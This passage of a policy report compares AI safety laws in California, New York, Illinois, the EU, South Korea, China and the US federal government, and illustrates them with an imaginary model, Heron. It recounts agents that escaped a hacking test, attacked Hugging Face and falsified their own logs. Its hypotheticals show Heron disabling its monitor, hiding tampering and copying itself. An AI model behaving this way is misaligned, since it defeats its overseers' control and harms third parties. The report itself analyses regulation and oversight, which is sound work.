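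If the incident counts, Northgate has until 19 March to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's 72 hours start when Northgate knows enough to reasonably believe a critical incident has occurred, even if it has not formally decided that one has, so its report is due by noon on Sunday 7 March. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and the report must go to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law*. If Heron had instead disabled hospital equipment and put patients in imminent danger, Northgate would have had 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

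If Northgate chose to tell nobody, each state could seek up to $1 million, for a total of $3 million, or 0.15 per cent of Northgate's annual revenue. If it concealed a second incident, the three states could seek up to $7 million more. These penalties are for concealing incidents. The laws set no separate fine for the break-in itself, though Northgate might owe one if it had also broken its own framework. The payroll company could sue for its losses under ordinary law.

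### The first year of SB 53

California faced a similar case in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators who worked on terms OpenAI had accepted.

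Snow's conclusion is debatable. Mission Local reported that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception to avoid monitoring. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but a hacking test is not obviously designed to elicit false logs. The office could still have decided that the agents had not materially increased catastrophic risk. Its spokesperson said that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but a disclosure law should collect evidence of attacks by agents that escaped their developer's control.

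Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Nobody can know whether an audit required by the bill would have happened in time or found the weakness the agents exploited. But mandatory audits would eventually have given some outsiders access that did not depend on OpenAI's consent.

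It is also hard to tell how well companies have complied with SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

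In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long study of SB 53. It calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The study is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, including basic choices such as how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Three of its writers, Scott Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had worked on the report that inspired SB 53, which is a reason to treat their praise with some caution and give more weight to their criticism of the law's gaps.

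Some writers think SB 53's main strength is its narrowness. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that a law based on disclosure leaves room for experiment and builds rules around demonstrated risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for leaving technical choices to developers but a poor one for a narrow duty to report incidents, because officials can respond to demonstrated risks only if they hear about them.

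In August, OpenAI itself asked for the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to consider extending the reporting duty to loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, as Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported. He also revived some ideas from the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

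Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". The Act requires annual recommendations on its definitions, but only on those that determine which models and developers it covers. This excludes the definition of a critical safety incident, where the largest gap appeared in the first year.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought a uniform national policy on AI. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override burdensome state AI laws. Congress had not done so by the end of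 the summer, and SB 53 remained in force.

The simplest argument for one national standard is cost. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS expects a federal law to reduce the burden of complying with a patchwork of state rules. But CSIS also found that American and foreign proposals repeatedly include the same few measures, such as a published safety framework, so the patchwork is still modest for frontier developers. In the example above, Northgate could send much the same report to all three states by the Sunday. The cost would rise if more states passed stricter and less similar laws. If twenty states each required a separate annual audit costing $2 million, Northgate would pay $40 million a year, largely for repeated work.

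Expertise and jurisdiction are better reasons for a national law. People use the same models across state borders, and federal agencies have access to classified information about cyberattacks and biological weapons that a state emergency office lacks. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he still preferred federal regulation and wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a method of training models through rewards. Newsom has also called for national rules.

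None of this justifies removing state laws before Congress has a replacement. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to take no action and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast. He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, but that depends on whether states could still require more. A federal minimum would extend disclosure to developers everywhere, but a federal maximum could abolish Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

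The state laws already allow for a federal standard. California and New York can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if it is at least as strict as their own. Illinois also lets developers rely on federal rules for risk assessment and audits, but only if those rules match its own requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. These provisions would remove most duplication without lowering protection, which weakens the cost argument for preemption.

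### What a number captures

Defining catastrophic risk by deaths and dollars gives lawyers a standard they can apply. A court can decide whether an accident injured more than 50 people, but it could not easily decide how far a model had reduced humanity's prospects. The definition also lets legislators who disagree about the risk of extinction support the same bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Developers must also assess the covered dangers now, even though the probability of the worst case is unsettled.

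The exact threshold of 50 victims is less important than it may appear. An early draft of SB 53 used more than 100, and another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also uses 100. No engineering or scientific finding justifies treating an accident that injures 51 people differently from one that injures 49. Legislators often have to draw such lines, as they do with speed limits, and either threshold would cover an engineered pandemic.

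A more serious problem is how the law treats probability. It covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk and does not define "material". Suppose Heron has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to an industrial accident that kills 60 people and a 0.01 per cent chance of escaping human control and killing all eight billion. Both outcomes pass the threshold of 50, but Northgate might reasonably assess the accident and dismiss the escape as too unlikely, even though the expected number of deaths is 0.6 from the accident and 800,000 from the escape. A better definition would tell developers to consider severity and probability together, though they would still have to estimate a probability that nobody can measure well.

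Defining incidents by their victims also focuses reporting on damage that has already happened. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, only deception can count without death, injury or a catastrophe. But a model may show early signs of lost control by copying itself, evading a monitor or entering a forbidden network without hurting anyone. A duty to report such near misses would fit existential risk much better, though it would be harder to define than one based on deaths and injuries, and officials would receive some false alarms.

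## 2024 to 2026: binding rules in the European Union and Asia

California lets developers decide how thoroughly to test their models, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. South Korea has a similar but less strict law. China strictly controls what chatbots tell the public, but addresses the risk of losing control of AI mainly through guidance.

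### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people had used a general-purpose model. Its draft sorted AI by use, so software that ranked job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that could do both did not fit this scheme. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties in November 2023 and preferred codes of conduct.

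Negotiators reached a compromise that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Only developers of models with systemic risk would also have to address large-scale dangers, and a code of practice would later explain how. These duties began in August 2025, but as Tech Policy Press pointed out, the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the duties for general-purpose models among those already in force.

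The Act's recitals, which explain the law without imposing duties, repeat the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about unintended issues of control. They also mention models that copy themselves or train other models. But they do not list extinction among the risks, and the largest chain of events they describe would affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community.

### From the threshold to the duties

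The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model's legal status therefore depends partly on what its competitors can do. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The developer of a model above the threshold may try to show that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog.

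Northgate, the imaginary developer of the model Heron, used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it, thirty times the European threshold. If training ran at a steady pace for 90 days, Heron passed the threshold after three days. Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires Northgate to notify the Commission within two weeks of Heron passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Northgate knew how much computation Heron would need before training started, so its notice could fall due before then.

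Article 55 then requires Northgate to:

- evaluate Heron by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI;
- protect Heron, and the computers that hold it, against theft and attack.

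Northgate would still have these duties if it published the weights under an open licence, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a company to reduce systemic risk regardless of its own framework, but the Act does not specify by how much. Under California's SB 53, a company can loosen its duties by rewriting its framework.

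The Act's definition of a serious incident is also wider than the American ones. It includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar threshold. If the payroll company that Heron broke into were European, the $40 million of damage would probably be enough to make the incident reportable, although it was not enough under the American laws.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and leaves room for doubt about what counts as an adequate evaluation. Independent experts addressed this in a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Only one of the code's three chapters, on safety and security, concerns models with systemic risk, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that signs this chapter must write a framework setting out how it will keep systemic risks "acceptable", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies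 had already written much the same kind of framework for themselves.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. Most fears of extinction involve a similar scenario. Northgate must therefore assess the chance that Heron escapes human control, however small it seems, whereas under SB 53 it might dismiss that chance as immaterial.

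ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says companies should complete this assessment cycle before each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. Northgate might begin with the scenario in which Heron disables its monitor and copies itself to another computer. The company would define levels of danger in advance, and might rate a model that hides its tampering as unacceptably dangerous. If tests showed Heron hiding its tampering in one run out of 200, Northgate would have to retrain the model or add a monitor that Heron could not reach, and then test again. It could go ahead only once it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

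The Code applies this rule to developing and using a model as well as selling it, so it resembles the promise that companies made in Seoul. Northgate still chooses the levels and makes the judgement, but it must defend both to a regulator. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, but it has signed the Code. The Code's rule may therefore restrain the company more than its current policy does, but only if the Commission is willing to challenge a weak definition of "acceptable".

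By the time Northgate releases Heron, it must normally give the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for thinking the risks are acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so Heron can go on sale the same day. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators after a proper search.

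A signatory must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. The five-day deadline applies if a model copies its own weights to an outside computer, even if nobody is hurt. The American laws have no equivalent rule for that kind of near miss.

### Signing, signing in part and refusing

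Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code. Amazon and IBM have also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused in July 2025, when its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the best-known Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

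Kaplan's objection to the Code's reach had some merit. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, for example, so a duty to use them comes mainly from the Code. But the Act still binds Meta, despite its refusal to sign the Code. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while Meta must do so another way and can expect more questions. xAI is in the same position on transparency and copyright, but on catastrophic risk it has accepted the same commitments as OpenAI.

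### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) described powers to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only one of the main powers.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Known use by early December 2026 |
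|---|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents and answers from a developer | Requests since late August |
| Evaluation | Obtain access to a model and test it, or appoint experts to do so | None |
| Corrective measures | Request safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

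For Northgate, with annual revenue of $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million, sixty times the Californian maximum for one violation.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is less likely because the 29th was a Saturday and Mätzler represents model developers before the AI Office.

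One group of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that the Commission asked, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. Another group, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That number therefore gives little indication of how many companies had to explain their safety measures.

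The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became more pointed after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had briefed the Commission by the end of July, The Financial Express reported, and they later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin, who cited Euronews. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about the incidents. It asked about all cases in which a model had breached containment ("loss-of-control incidents"), whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

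Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She told journalists in Lisbon that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This seriously limits any duty to report, because a developer cannot report an escape within two days if it has not noticed it.

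In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The Commission began using its powers within about three weeks, which is quick for a new regulator. It is less certain that it can test a frontier model well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and in September the Commission was still working on its own secure test environments (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute has experienced testers but, unlike the Commission, cannot demand a model.

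Several organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, signed an open letter to EU leaders urging the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fining companies and removing models from the market. According to Uuk, the letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. The second request matters more at present, because a regulator that cannot check a company's evidence has little basis for withdrawing its model.

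### Whether the Act covers a test

OpenAI and Anthropic might argue that the Act does not apply to the incidents, because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but some lawyers think it covers agents that escaped from a company's own tests.

A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

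Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. A test that reaches a third party's computers has also left the laboratory, even if its designers did not intend that. The lawyers' argument is stronger for a model that the company has never sold, because Article 55 applies to companies that put models on the market. No court has ruled on the question.

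The stage at which a law begins to apply matters a great deal for existential risk, because an AI system could escape human control while its developer is still using it internally. A law that began to apply only after the escape could punish the developer but would do little to prevent the harm. The Code is more useful here because it requires signatories to assess risks before large training runs.

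### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by decree. They must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how severely it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. Heron would exceed the compute threshold but might not meet the other conditions.

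The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that defies the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, which Northgate earns in less than six minutes. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The law requires frontier developers to manage risk, but its penalties give them little reason to do so if compliance is expensive. Article 32 refers to risks and safety incidents in general and does not mention loss of control or extinction.

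### China

China has no general AI law. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this works much like requiring a licence before release, which is a stronger control than anything in the AI Act.

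The Chinese authorities use that control mainly to regulate content. The Measures forbid output that endangers national security, undermines state power or discriminates, and require developers to respect intellectual property and privacy. They do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public. If Northgate were Chinese, it would need to register before selling Heron as a chatbot, but the Measures would not cover Heron's tampering with a monitor inside the company.

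The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and linked it to human survival. The framework is more explicit about existential danger than the AI Act or SB 53, but it is guidance, and developers face no specific penalty for ignoring it.

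Seventeen Chinese companies also signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warning. It covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, self-replication and deception. These documents undermine the claim that China ignores these risks, but they do not show that the government would stop a leading model because of them.

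### Thresholds that age

Europe and South Korea both identify dangerous models partly by the number of operations used to train them, and any fixed threshold can become outdated. One complaint is that it becomes too low. When the European Commission explained its threshold in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies trained models with systemic risk. If the largest training runs quadrupled every year, they would be 64 times as large after three years, and a model at the original threshold would use less than 2 per cent of the compute of a leading one. Smaller companies would then have duties meant for frontier developers.

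The compute threshold can also become too high. If better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a third of the compute each year, after three years a model that once took 10^25 operations to train takes about 3.7 × 10^23. It still has the abilities that worried legislators, but the law no longer presumes that it poses a systemic risk.

Raising the threshold would remedy the first problem, and lowering it would remedy the second. The Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, favours raising it. But a model that can guide an amateur through making a virus becomes safer only if society improves its defences, not because a competitor builds a better model. Someone concerned mainly with catastrophe therefore has good reason to keep the threshold low.

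The Act tries to keep its threshold from becoming outdated in several ways. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and Recital 111 calls for capability benchmarks to supplement it. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and a company whose model exceeds it can contest the presumption of systemic risk. But the threshold in the consolidated text of July 2026 is still 10^25, and designation helps only if someone notices the smaller model in time.

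Even so, the objection is weaker if regulators use compute only to choose which models to examine, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A threshold that is too low then makes some developers of harmless models file paperwork or argue for an exemption, which is a smaller mistake than leaving a dangerous model unexamined.

### The cost of delay

Kaplan also argued that the Code would hold back frontier AI in Europe. The same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Legislators later granted much of that delay for high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models.

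The Act itself requires little waiting before a release. Northgate needs no approval, and it can prepare its report while engineers finish their own tests. A company that already writes a safety framework for California can reuse much of it. If an evaluation uncovers a serious fault, Heron will be late, but the law is meant to cause delay in that case. Outside evaluation is the most likely source of unproductive delay, because qualified testers are scarce.

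Suppose the evaluation delays Heron's European launch by six weeks, and Northgate expects to earn $500 million a year from Heron in Europe. Northgate would lose about $58 million in revenue, almost as much as the largest possible fine. A company that thought only about money might therefore skip the evaluation and risk a fine, particularly if it expected less than the maximum. The Commission's power to seek a model's withdrawal is the stronger deterrent, because it puts the whole $500 million at risk.

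Companies can also respond by leaving the European market. If burdensome rules led Northgate to do so, Europeans would lose any benefits from Heron, and the Commission would lose most of its influence over Northgate. Europeans would not be much safer from loss of control, because a model that escaped from a computer in Texas could still reach them.

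## April to August 2026: Washington reviews new models and suspends two

The US government has gone further than the European Commission, which has yet to seek the withdrawal of a frontier model. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models.

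### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated takeover of a company network. Anthropic offered it to selected partners, who could strengthen their defences before the technology spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration disliked safety rules, but a model that could find long-overlooked flaws in important software was a security problem, and officials could address it without taking a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the government on the new policy for the ten weeks up to 30 June, so the talks began in late April.

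On 19 May the White House's cyber office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on an order that Trump might sign that Thursday, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that Trump called off the signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The draft would have let officials examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

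### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Much of it directed agencies to defend government networks against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a test and a procedure.

A classified cyber benchmark identifies covered frontier models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, decides which models pass its threshold. The NSA has expertise in hacking, but it also has a use for models that are good at it. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

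Under the procedure, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to hospitals and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could examine it from 1 September. The partners would then have a month to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, though the order does not specify how long this second stage should last. Early access is a sensible defence against hacking, because people can repair software, but it would do much less against a model that resists its developer's control.

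The order's clause on mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits limits only what section 3 itself authorises, so it is not a general ban. The text in the Federal Register preserves the powers that other laws give to agencies, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers helped Anthropic attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Amazon researchers still found a way past them, and the government learned of their report.

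At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, after a series of phone calls, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company gave either model to any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

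Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, whether his department had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

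Lutnick partly relented on 26 June, allowing listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list included more than 100 organisations, some of them federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained suspended. The less protected model came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted the listed users more than it trusted safeguards.

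Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI, the US testing institute, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

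### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's first letter explained little, so the government's case has to be drawn from later statements. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, gave a fuller explanation, which the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic gave their accounts in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

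| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass unlocked | Abilities that Sacks likened to a cyberweapon | Minor flaws that weaker models could also find |
| What officials asked for | A repair or a withdrawal, which Anthropic refused | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, without details of the problem |
| How the company responded | It brushed off the first warnings | It reached the White House within 15 minutes and never refused a repair |
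| What evidence there was | The government's own assessment of the model | A verbal description, and a report that showed nothing unusual |

Anthropic offered more specific evidence, naming eight other models that could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the directive denied foreigners a capability they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in saying so because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but other researchers could repeat its comparison. CAISI's reported view of the old safeguards also supports Anthropic's case, because officials had considered those safeguards inadequate.

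An official who had just heard from a large cloud company that a public model's protections had failed could still reasonably want it offline while experts checked. The one demonstration had a minor result, but a skilled attacker might have got something worse by the same method. This reasoning supports a suspension of a few days better than one of eighteen days, unless the experts found something that the government has not disclosed.

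### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, covers the risk that goods or technology will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It lets the department impose a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China.

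Export law can apply inside the United States. If Northgate gave secret technical plans to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, the law could treat this as an export to Canada. The same reasoning would apply fairly well to a copy of Heron's weights. But an ordinary customer in Toronto only sends Heron a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Northgate's servers.

The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside these rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power. The government might reply that a rival can ask a model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access gives away the technology. Harvard Law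 Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a reason to doubt this. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

It is also odd to apply a provision about military intelligence in a few countries to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might qualify if they help someone build hacking tools. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, which left the legal question open.

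The procedure also had few checks. Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. So the government could shut off a product with hundreds of millions of users after less review than it might give a single shipment of electronics.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

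The framework's contents are known only from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This avoids testing a weaker early version, though by then a company may have used the model internally for months. During the review, the company would store the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. If that report is accurate, the framework limits internal use for a few weeks, which California's disclosure law does not do.

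The framework leaves out open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Chinese developers were unlikely to join a voluntary American review anyway. The omission matters more for American open models, because nobody can recall their weights after release. Some open-model developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

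Companies do not have to disclose that they took part in the reviews, so little is known about who has. Google said in July that it had given the government Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the American reviewers saw Astra attack forbidden targets, as AISI's testers did in simulations.

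### Reasons for secrecy

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios, for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that the administration would not "broadcast" even unclassified material to everyone, which states the policy more than it explains it.

According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. It also requested the list of trusted partners and the legal basis for the framework. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records included a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government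 cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged or internal deliberations. The exemption for classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the framework is partly classified or was classified later.

There is a good case for hiding the test. Developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them, and a foreign intelligence service might learn from a precise threshold which abilities the NSA fears. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, so the government could still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and what a company can do if it disagrees. An examination board similarly keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus, the date and the way to appeal.

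Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy does most harm to the companies that took no part in the discussions, since they cannot prepare for a review whose terms they have not seen. It also prevents the public from learning anything from a favourable result. If Heron passed, a hospital would not know how long reviewers had tested it.

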